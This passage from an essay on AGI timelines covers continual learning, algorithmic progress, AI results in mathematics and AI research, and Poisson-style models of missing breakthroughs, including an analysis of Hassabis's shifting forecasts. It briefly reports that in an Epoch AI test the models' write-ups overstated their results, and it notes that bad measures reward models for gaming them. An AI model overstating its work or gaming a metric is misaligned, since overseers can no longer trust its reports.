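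Long-term memory has improved more, because an agent can write notes to a file and read them later. This helps with very long projects. The AI agents that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems each with a million-dollar reward, seem to have done the equivalent of about a thousand years of thinking. Notes are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words. An agent can record that a client dislikes jargon, but that won't give it an experienced writer's feel for what the client wants.

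The evidence about world models is also mixed. Anthropic's Fable 5 finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours using only what was on the screen, which is about as fast as a person. A year and a half earlier, Anthropic's models were terrible at Pokémon. Perception is still a weakness, though, and Patel considers the speed at which people master unfamiliar video games one of the main differences between them and AI. Robots also lag well behind software. In November, the AI researcher Ege Erdil forecast that in 2027 AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

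Consistency matters because long jobs have many steps. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the job, it has only a 12% chance of completing twenty steps. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. In September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the best models had a time horizon of more than 16 hours at a 50% success rate but only about three hours at 80%. (That is far below the 26.7 hours that Naam derived from benchmarks for the same success rate.)

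Known methods produced the past two years of progress on consistency, and the arithmetic shows how a modest further gain could make agents much more useful. Continual learning is the ability most likely to need a new idea, because companies have mostly worked around the problem rather than solved it.

### What counts as a breakthrough?

Even past advances are hard to classify. Nearly all current language models use a neural-network design called the transformer. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time. Around 2014, researchers added "attention", which lets the network give most weight to the words most relevant to the one it is producing. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by a team mostly from Google, showed that a network could rely on attention alone, without reading word by word. Computers could then process all the words of a training passage in parallel, which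 made it practical to train on far more text.

More computing power alone would not have produced the transformer, which suggests it was a breakthrough. But most of the parts already existed. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented it two years earlier. Its inventors built it to improve translation, and it became clear only later that the same design could write essays and generate images. Someone watching in 2017 could easily have taken it for a useful refinement.

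Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Developers give a model a problem with a checkable answer, have it write out its reasoning, and adjust its parameters to make reasoning that led to the right answer more likely. Reinforcement learning was decades old when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024. Before 2023 the method hadn't seemed to work for language models, because they made too many mistakes and rarely reached a correct answer that training could reinforce. Larger and better pretrained models reached correct answers often enough for the method to work. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon showed that a simple version worked, with only about $1 million of computing power for the reinforcement learning.

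So scaling made an old idea work, and the effect was large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A forecaster in 2023 who looked only at pretraining would have missed this improvement.

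80,000 Hours calls advances like this new "drivers" of progress and estimates that one has arrived every one or two years. More fundamental advances, such as the transformer or deep learning, have arrived roughly once a decade. Two people who disagree about whether AGI needs a breakthrough may both expect it to need another driver or two, and differ only on whether to call that a breakthrough. They disagree about the future only if one of them thinks AGI needs an advance on the scale of deep learning.

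### Better algorithms

Algorithms have improved so much that "scaling" is a misleading name for what AI companies do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so these far more capable models used less than five times as much computation.

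*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If training compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 24-fold, and algorithms account for about 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Their share falls to 44% if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the figure 80,000 Hours uses.

Efficiency gains don't necessarily mean that companies keep having breakthroughs. The estimates measure how efficiently developers can reach a capability that AI already has, and hundreds of small refinements can add up to the same sixfold gain as one major idea. To find out which kind of improvement mattered most in pretraining, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better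 designs, and that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways to generate artificial examples. This suggests that pretraining has improved mostly by refinement since 2019, but the comparison starts two years after the transformer was introduced and leaves out reinforcement learning.

Better algorithms also depend on computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If companies could no longer buy chips at the current rate, algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

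For now, progress in pretraining is speeding up. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders can't tell from the curve alone whether the cause was more computation, better data or a new design, but it is still strong evidence against the claim, common in 2024, that pretraining had stopped producing gains. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

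### Can AI have the missing idea?

If AI can come up with new ideas itself, a missing idea is a smaller obstacle to AGI. The best evidence that it can comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

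The counts suggest that AI's success in mathematics extends beyond finding counterexamples, although Patel thinks its progress has leaned towards them, since a single one can disprove a general claim. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In October OpenAI published results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 21% of these results were counterexamples. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. The paper very roughly estimates the cost of each result at $100 to $1,000, and at that price a method that usually fails can still produce many discoveries.

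Some of the solutions struck mathematicians as original. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used in his own work, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. The model used it to solve two problems he thought could hardly be further apart, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also credits the papers with clever new ideas.

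Sauer's example shows the model recognising where a known technique would help, which is how people make many discoveries too. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that mathematics also involves asking powerful questions and opening new fields, and he sees very little evidence that AI can do either. People had already stated all 372 problems and agreed on what would count as a solution, whereas someone looking for the idea still needed for AGI may first have to work out what the problem is.

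Patel accepts most of Ord's point but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new theory is often worth more to them than the answer to any one question. An AI company mainly wants a training method that works better, whether or not anyone knows why. Patel thinks such methods come from persisting and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, both of which AI has done very well in mathematics.

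The critic Cindy Wu objects that a researcher first has to choose what to measure. A bad measure rewards models for gaming it, and she thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into good measures. Patel replies that good measures already exist. Pretraining loss is one, and others could be how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar game, or whether one trained only on writing up to 1700 could discover general relativity. He adds that improvements found on narrow tests often apply more generally. Developers built the transformer for translation, and developed reasoning models using school mathematics and simple coding problems.

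Those examples show that a narrow measure can lead to a general method. But people chose those measures, and we remember them because they worked. Researchers have also used narrow tests to improve many methods that never proved useful elsewhere.

### Tests on AI research itself

A few experiments test AI's research abilities more directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran every experiment so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

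Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without matching the human method, but they had already been exposed to it, so their results don't show how well they can invent.

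In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who worked on the study, says in a post that it showed limits in the agents' creativity and judgement, though he thinks AI may overcome them soon.

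These results can all be true, because a researcher can be very good at choosing the next experiment within a project and still fail to think of a new method. Finding something that nobody has told the AI to look for is closer to what a conceptual breakthrough would require, so the two negative studies bear more directly on the question. But both are small. The first covers one training method and the second covers two research questions, and Epoch AI's clean comparison used models that are no longer the best. If research ability really doubles every three months, an autumn result could be badly out of date by spring. Repeating Epoch AI's test with a new human method that the latest models haven't seen would be more informative here than a further rise in coding scores.

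### Why Patel changed his mind and Erdil did not

Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back. On an earlier episode of the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. In November 2026 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

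He still thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities, but he has changed his estimate of how soon AI could help supply them. Two years ago he had asked Amodei why language models, which know so much about many fields, weren't connecting ideas to make discoveries. He took the mathematical results as an answer. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would remove many weaknesses without people having to solve each one first. Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar prediction about one such weakness, the large amounts of data that models need to learn.

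Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, as well as company data on how much research AI already does. Over the summer, the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by AI use increased their daily use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

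Spending and delegation show how much companies use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries, an objection Narayanan makes to Anthropic's figure. He says many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, because people still do the work between the clearly defined tasks. He expects the same in research. He also worries that if every researcher relies on similar models, their ideas will become more alike, which would be especially harmful if the field needs an unusual idea.

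In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off an explosion in software progress within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In such an explosion, better AI would speed up research, which would improve AI further, on roughly the same chips and data. Erdil accepts that this could happen, but thinks there isn't enough evidence that the feedback loop would continue for long.

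A formula in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows why chips could be the obstacle. It resembles Cotra's but gives labour slightly more weight than computing power, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.5 each. With a fixed number of chips, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. Erdil's example of an explosion, ten years of progress in six months, is 20 times the usual pace and would take about 230 times the labour, even if new ideas never became harder to find. The AI workers would also need chips to run on. Tadepalli also argues that, after accounting for growth in Anthropic's research computing, AI explains less than half of the company's acceleration, not the 80% that METR estimated.

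Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, which requires much more than automated AI research. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview, Erdil and the economist Tamay Besiroglu compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which depended on new developments in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. Very capable AI would likewise be one part of a larger transition. Someone with this view can expect rapid progress in AI and still put full automation more than a decade away. For 2027, for example, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games.

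## How can an undiscovered idea be given a probability?

Someone who believes AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet can still estimate how likely AGI is within five years. Davidson's base-rate model treated AGI's arrival as a single event. A forecaster can instead guess separately how many ideas are missing, how often such ideas arrive, and how long developers take to put them to use.

### Counting past insights

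The Median Group, a small research organisation, built an interactive forecasting model that uses this approach. It assumes that AI advances through insights, meaning improvements in understanding that let a system do more with the same resources. A dated list of past insights gives the rate of discovery. The forecaster combines that rate with an estimate of the share of necessary insights already found.

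Suppose a list has 60 insights from the seventy years since 1956, and a forecaster thinks they make up 80% of what AGI needs. Finding the other 15 would take 17.5 years at the old pace. A stricter historian might count only four great insights in the same period. If those four are also 80% of the total, one is missing, and the expected wait is still 17.5 years. The length of the list cancels out, so if people have found a share s of the insights in T years, the expected wait for the rest is T × (1 − s)/s. For a five-year wait after these seventy years, s has to be 70/75, or 93%.

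Nobody knows that share. A forecaster who thought every value from 0% to 100% equally likely would assign a 7% chance to it being above 93%, almost exactly what Laplace's rule gives. The list therefore gives a better estimate than the count of years alone only if the forecaster has some idea of how much is left.

The length of the list does affect the five-year odds, even though it doesn't affect the average wait.

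| Insights found in 70 years | Insights missing | Expected wait | Chance of finding them all within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 17.5 years | 25% |
| 12 | 3 | 17.5 years | 6% |
| 60 | 15 | 17.5 years | Less than 0.01% |

One discovery could come next month, but fifteen within five years would take extraordinary luck. People who say AGI needs "one or two breakthroughs" are counting in large units, and that choice alone makes an early arrival look much more likely than it would to someone counting dozens of smaller insights.

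Ryan Greenblatt also counts in large units, estimating about one major breakthrough a decade at the level of research effort between 2010 and 2020. The field has grown since then. If it grew at 11% a year, Davidson's figure for AI papers, it would be about three times as large in 2026 as in 2015. Breakthroughs would then arrive at about 0.3 a year if their rate rose in proportion to effort. The rate would stay at about 0.1 a year if each breakthrough took three times as much work as before, or if most of the newcomers were refining existing methods.

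### From a rate to a probability

The Poisson distribution turns a rate into a probability. It describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate, such as calls reaching a switchboard. If the average number of breakthroughs in a period is m, the chance of none is e^(−m), and the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m). The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − e^(−m), and the chance of at least two is 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m).

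At 0.1 breakthroughs a year, m is 0.5 over five years. At 0.3 a year, it is 1.5.

| Ideas still missing | Chance of having them all in five years, at 0.1 a year | At 0.3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 39% | 78% |
| Two | 9% | 44% |
| Three | 1% | 19% |

If two ideas are missing instead of one, the chance falls by more than three quarters at the lower rate, but by a little under half at the higher rate.

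A forecaster who doesn't know how many ideas are missing can assign a probability to each possible number. Suppose Anna gives 25% to none, 35% to one, 25% to two and 15% to three. If researchers find missing ideas at an average rate of 0.1 a year, her probability of AGI within five years is 0.25 + (0.35 × 0.39) + (0.25 × 0.09) + (0.15 × 0.01), or about 41%. At 0.3 a year, it is about 66%.

At the lower rate, 25 of the 41 percentage points come from the possibility that nothing is missing, so Anna's forecast is mostly a judgement about present methods rather than future discoveries. Evidence that known methods fall short would lower her forecast from 41% to about 22%, or from 66% to about 55% at the higher rate.

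These totals are too high in one respect, because they are calculated as if AGI were certain within five years when no idea is missing, and immediate once the last missing idea is found. If known methods have only a 70% chance of producing AGI in time even when no new idea is needed, the totals fall to 34% and 59%. If developers also need two years to build a working system around the last missing idea, that idea has to be found within three years, and the totals fall to 28% and 45%.

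The two-year delay is a guess, since past delays have ranged from months to decades. 80,000 Hours traces deep learning to insights from the 1970s and 1980s, which researchers could exploit only decades later, once they had enough data and computing power. GPT-3 came three years after the translation paper that introduced the transformer. OpenAI followed its first reasoning model with the much stronger o3 about three months later. Delays may be shorter now because companies already have the chips, data and staff to try an idea at full scale. An idea that needed a new kind of hardware, or data that nobody has collected, could still take many years.

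### Working backwards from Hassabis's odds

If someone states both a probability and a number of missing ideas, we can use the same arithmetic to work out how fast they must expect ideas to arrive.

At Davos in January 2026, a moderator reminded Demis Hassabis that he had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline" and that "one or two missing ingredients" might remain. He had in mind the ability to come up with a question or theory, rather than solve a problem that somebody else had stated.

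Suppose one and two missing ideas are equally likely, and five years remain. If m is the expected number of ideas found in that time, the chance of success is 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m/2), which equals one half when m is about 1.15. That means 0.23 ideas a year, or one about every 4.4 years, which is more than twice Greenblatt's rate for major breakthroughs. If the last idea takes two years to put to use, keeping the chance at one half requires an idea about every two and a half years.

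The result depends heavily on how many ideas are missing. A 50% chance of finding them all within five years requires, on average, one discovery every seven years if exactly one idea is missing, and about one every two years if exactly three are.

Hassabis had described the problem differently six months earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* from July 2025. He also gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 there, but called it "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needed anything new or whether scaling existing methods would be enough. About half of his company's resources were going into new ideas. If existing methods were certain to produce AGI by 2030 in the half of cases where they were enough, those cases would account for the whole 50%, leaving no chance that new ideas would produce it by then. If existing methods had a 70% chance of producing AGI by 2030 in those cases,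 they would account for 35 percentage points. The other 15 would have to come from the cases in which one or two ideas were missing, which would require discovering about one idea every eight years.

So Hassabis's 50% implies a discovery every eight years on one description and every four on the other. He probably never did this calculation, and both descriptions may express the same loose impression. But anyone judging whether his odds are reasonable has to check a different claim for each description.

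### How his date moved

Headlines in October 2026 reported that Hassabis had cut his forecast from "three to five years" to "two to three". The available transcripts of the original interviews show a smaller change.

| When he spoke | What he said | Arrival date implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to early 2030 |
| July 2025 | 50% within five years | 2030 |
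| January 2026 (Davos) | Same timeline as before | 2030 |
| May 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

80,000 Hours quotes the January 2025 figure. The May 2026 figure comes from a conversation at Stanford; McDowell (2026) published the transcript in June. That same month, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible, and he was more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

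The best available accounts of Hassabis's October forecast are reports of an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. That is his usual demanding standard, so a looser definition probably doesn't explain the earlier date. Hunt (2026) quotes him in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer".

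The October window lies entirely inside the one from January 2025. Over those 21 months, his estimate of the time remaining fell from about four years to about two and a half, a drop almost equal to the time that had passed. Compared with his July 2025 forecast, though, his expected date moved about a year earlier. His statements also aren't always consistent. In the month of the Davos meeting, he told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, which agrees with a 50% chance by the end of 2030 only at the very edge of the range.

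Still, an unchanged date is informative. In the Poisson model with one or two ideas missing, waiting doesn't bring AGI closer unless somebody finds one. If no idea arrived between January and October, the 50% date should have moved nine months later. For Hassabis to move it earlier, he must have come to think that one of the missing ideas had been found, that fewer were missing to begin with, or that they arrive faster.

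Suppose his median is now two and a half years. If one and two missing ideas are still equally likely, the ideas would have to arrive every 2.2 years on average, about twice as fast as in January. Or he could keep the old rate and put about 31% on nothing being missing, in which case AGI would be certain to arrive within the two and a half years. His remark to Axios about the technical path fits the second explanation better. 澎湃新闻 links the new forecast partly to his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, which planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. A successful drug-discovery system would show that specialised AI is valuable, but it wouldn't be strong evidence of how many ideas a general system still lacks.

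### Are we a few ideas away, or many?

Hassabis's count assumes that only a few ideas are missing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researches how to reduce the danger from AGI, thinks there could be many. In his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave AGI a 3–10% chance within ten to fifteen years and put his median around 2075. Spread evenly, the 3–10% chance comes to between 1% and 5% for any five years of that period.

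He also said that, to build a model, he would start with a mixture of Erlang distributions, each of which gives the waiting time for a set number of events that arrive one after another at a steady rate. Anna's calculation uses the same mathematics. He would then stretch the result to reflect how many people are doing original AI research in each period. He stressed that his figures were guesses and that he had "almost no idea about how much more understanding is needed".

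If several ideas have to come in sequence, the hazard rate starts low and climbs. If two ideas are missing and each is found at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of finding both in the first year is about 0.5%. After ten years without AGI, the yearly chance is about 5%, because by then somebody may well have found the first idea. Someone who believes many ideas are missing therefore has good reason to think AGI is unlikely in the next five years and more likely later.

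Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, thinks the hazard is high now. He and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated the matter in 2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, where Benson-Tilsen put Demski's estimate at around 50% by 2029 for a general intelligence that rapidly improves itself without limit. Most definitions of AGI are less demanding than that.

Demski began by extrapolating from past models. He argued that GPT-1 wrote roughly like a child in elementary school, GPT-3 like a high-school student and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learned mainly from human-written text. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as stated.

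Demski's better argument is that companies have got past such limits before. A model that only imitates text is limited to what people can write in large amounts. In late 2022, OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024, it added reasoning training, which let models learn from correct solutions no human had written. Demski counted these as two big pivots in four years and asked what the next four might bring.

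Two in four years is a rate of 0.5 a year, which would raise Anna's total from 41% or 66% to 82%. But with only two events, the usual 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.06 to 1.8 a year, which puts Anna's total anywhere from 35% to nearly 100%. The rate also applies only if the missing ideas are as big as the pivots, which Benson-Tilsen would deny. He holds that evolution found a large set of algorithmic ideas through a very rich search, that humans have rediscovered only a few of them, and that today's systems learn too slowly and transfer knowledge too poorly to contain the rest.

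He is especially critical of claims that AGI "just needs" one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or self-play. The same label can cover a simple version of an idea and a far more powerful one. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, learned through self-play, improving by competing against itself, but children's play involves many more ideas than that. When a forecaster counts "continual learning" as one missing idea, the true number might be one or six.

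An attendee at an earlier debate between the two argued that whenever a critic names a weakness of language models, an optimist can suggest a way round it, but after enough rounds the optimist should expect further weaknesses that nobody has named. Demski replied that researchers who fail to fix a weakness can try again, so they don't need a theory that covers every weakness in advance. Demski added that they don't need to fix every weakness themselves, because an AI that is good enough at research could take over.

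Demski's first reply shows that unknown weaknesses needn't stop progress, but overcoming each one still takes time, and a five-year forecast depends on how much. His second reply is much stronger if AI already speeds up research as METR estimated. He also pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Some models matched GPT-2 with modest changes to their design and repeated passes over the text, which suggests that today's methods could work with much less data.

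Some of the evidence has changed since the debate. Demski had conceded that models asked to prove a new theorem usually made a basic logical error, often by assuming the conclusion. According to 80,000 Hours, AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026, many of them open for decades, so this weakness did not last. Benson-Tilsen's main test is whether a system can form new concepts for itself, as he thinks children do when they learn what a chair is before they learn the word. The mathematical results are less direct evidence on that test, because the most striking solutions often applied a known technique to a distant field.

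Demski also admitted that his own estimate was unstable. His median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen, but only years away after he talked with Daniel Kokotajlo. Good arguments should change a forecast, but a forecast that depends on the latest conversation contains very little information about AI.

### Would the odds fall after 2030?

Many people who expect AGI soon also think the yearly chance will drop if it hasn't arrived by about 2030. According to 80,000 Hours, the main reason is that AI companies can't keep increasing their computing power and research staff at the present rate much beyond that date. It concludes, roughly, that either AI becomes able to sustain its own progress by around 2030 or progress slows significantly.

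Spending on training has a limit. Amodei projected that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would be possible by about 2028 and would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies can afford. If the cost then tripled every year, the 2030 model would cost $90 billion and the 2032 model $810 billion. Reinforcement learning can't fill the gap as it did in 2024, because it already takes up more than half of training compute.

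The researcher Carl Shulman had used the same premise to argue that the chance of AGI is unusually high now. Companies are increasing computing power several times faster than in most of AI's history, so if AGI becomes possible at some unknown level of computing power, they are more likely to reach it in any given year. At fourfold growth a year, computing power doubles twice a year. At 1.5-fold growth, it takes about twenty months to double once. If growth slowed from the first rate to the second, a forecaster who thinks every doubling is equally likely to produce AGI should cut the yearly chance by about 70%.

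Benson-Tilsen thinks Shulman's argument works only if all the necessary inputs are growing. In his view, the scarcest input is original thought about the nature of intelligence, which has grown much more slowly than computing power. New researchers tend to work on similar problems and mostly extend existing ideas, and adding people does little to speed up discoveries that must come in sequence. If so, the hazard is lower today than Shulman supposes, and its later decline would be smaller.

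He also doubts that the hazard could fall suddenly. Money and chips take time to reach the right projects, and a discovery made in 2029 may need years of further work. These delays should spread the decline over many years, though a forecaster might still reasonably expect one as people learn that today's methods are not enough.

Anna's distribution shows how different the possibilities are. Each row of the table assumes that she was right about how many ideas might be missing and that there are no delays in using them.

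| Breakthroughs a year | Chance of AGI in the first five years | Chance in the next five, if it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 41% | 23% |
| 0.3 throughout | 66% | 61% |
| 0.3 for five years, then 0.1 | 66% | 26% |

If the discovery rate stays at 0.1 a year, her odds nearly halve even though research hasn't slowed, because five years of failure rule out the possibility that nothing was missing. If the rate stays at 0.3, her odds hardly change. They fall from 66% to 26% only if the rate drops to a third of its earlier level.

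Growth in computing power and staff could stop in 2030 while both remained at record levels. The rate of discovery would then level off if it depends on how much research people do each year. It would fall if, as Davidson assumed, each discovery takes a certain percentage increase in all the research done so far. 80,000 Hours' argument leaves open which of these is right. Past experience supports something close to Davidson's view for small improvements, since each tends to take more work than the last. There have been too few major breakthroughs to tell whether they follow the same pattern. 80,000 Hours doesn't assume a sudden drop after 2030 either, since it puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

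### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can give an undiscovered idea a probability. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that we cannot use any scientific method to predict today what we will only discover tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To make this prediction, the person has to describe a wheel, and in doing so has already invented it.

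Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not predicting that one will happen, and he accepted that some kinds of social prediction were possible. A patent office can forecast how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what people will invent. "One major AI breakthrough a decade" is the same kind of forecast.

But the argument does apply to the other half of the calculation, the number of ideas still missing. An insurer never has to say how many more fires must happen before some other event. A forecaster who says that AGI is two ideas away needs to know what a complete design would contain, at least well enough to see two gaps in it, and someone who knew that much would be partway to filling them. The count of missing ideas is therefore the least reliable number in the calculation, and a wide spread like Anna's is more defensible than a confident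 "one or two".

### Discoveries that nobody noticed

People often recognise an idea's importance only years later, as they did with the transformer. Hassabis said at Stanford that how well transformers worked for language was probably his only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years. He had not expected a system to learn language so well from the internet without acting in the world, even though he was running one of the world's leading AI laboratories at the time.

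This makes any count of recent breakthroughs unreliable. A list drawn up in 2018 might have left out the transformer, and one drawn up today may leave out something from 2025, which would make the estimated rate too low. The estimate can also be too high, because an idea looks more decisive once people know that it worked, and historians may count a useful refinement as a breakthrough.

If the last idea AGI needs is already in print but unrecognised, it has been discovered, and only the delay after discovery remains. The neural-network ideas of the 1980s were in this position for decades. A forecaster can allow for this by moving some probability from "one missing" to "none missing". If Anna moves ten points, her total at the lower rate rises from 41% to 47%. She would then need to estimate the delay more carefully, because an unused idea may need computing power or data that nobody has yet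 applied to it.

### Ideas that depend on one another

The Poisson calculation assumes that breakthroughs arrive independently and one at a time. If they don't, the chance of getting two can be much higher.

| How two missing ideas arrive | Chance of both in five years, at 0.1 a year | At 0.3 a year |
|---|---|---|
| The second can come only after the first | 9% | 44% |
| Separate teams can find them in either order | 15% | 60% |
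| Whoever finds one immediately finds the other | 39% | 78% |

The rates here apply to each idea separately. Benson-Tilsen expects something like the first row, because he thinks many insights depend on earlier ones. The last row is an extreme case, but one advance often enables another. Better pretraining, for example, made it possible to train models to reason.

The rate can also change, especially if AI starts producing ideas itself. If the rate starts at 0.1 a year and rises by half every year, the five-year chance of one idea is 73%, compared with 39% at a constant rate, and the chance of two is 38% instead of 9%. In July 2025 Hassabis told Fridman that no system had unequivocally shown it could make a leap like the transformer, as opposed to a series of small improvements. AI has since made original discoveries in mathematics, but it did badly at inventing a new training method in Epoch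 AI's test. A forecaster who expects the rate to rise quickly is therefore relying on a kind of AI research that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

### Experts who thought it was far away

People closest to a discovery have sometimes dismissed it just before it happened. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within weeks.

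Hassabis has similar stories from his own work. DeepMind's first game-playing system spent months unable to win a single point at *Pong*, the simplest of the Atari games. With money running out, he began to wonder whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the system won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. Later, DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded at predicting the shapes of proteins, which most people had thought was at least ten or twenty years away because there were only about 150,000 known structures to learn from.

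We remember these stories because they ended in success. Plenty of other researchers must have thought a breakthrough was far away and been right, but we rarely hear about them. Without knowing how many there were, we can't work out how much an expert's doubt should count.

A surprise breakthrough is consistent with the Poisson model. If breakthroughs occur at a steady average rate of 0.1 a year, the year before one is like any other, and a well-informed person would still put the chance at about 10%. When nobody can see how to make a discovery, that lowers its probability only to the extent that people usually see discoveries coming. If researchers can recognise half of all breakthroughs a year ahead, never raise a false alarm, and currently see nothing coming, the chance for the next year falls from 10% to about 5%. If they can recognise only one in ten, it falls to about 9%.

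## How accurate have short-range AI forecasts been?

Nobody can score a five-year forecast of AGI until the five years are up, but many of the narrower forecasts people have made about AI since the 1950s can already be checked. Most of the famous ones overestimated how quickly AI would progress. The forecasts that researchers have collected and scored since 2018 have a more mixed record, and they have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its abilities.

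### Promises that came due

In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the prediction. The theorem took about as long, if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program settled in 1996. Simon had some grounds for confidence, since he and Allen Newell had recently written a program that proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on logic. But he couldn't infer from one program how fast later ones would improve. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

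Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

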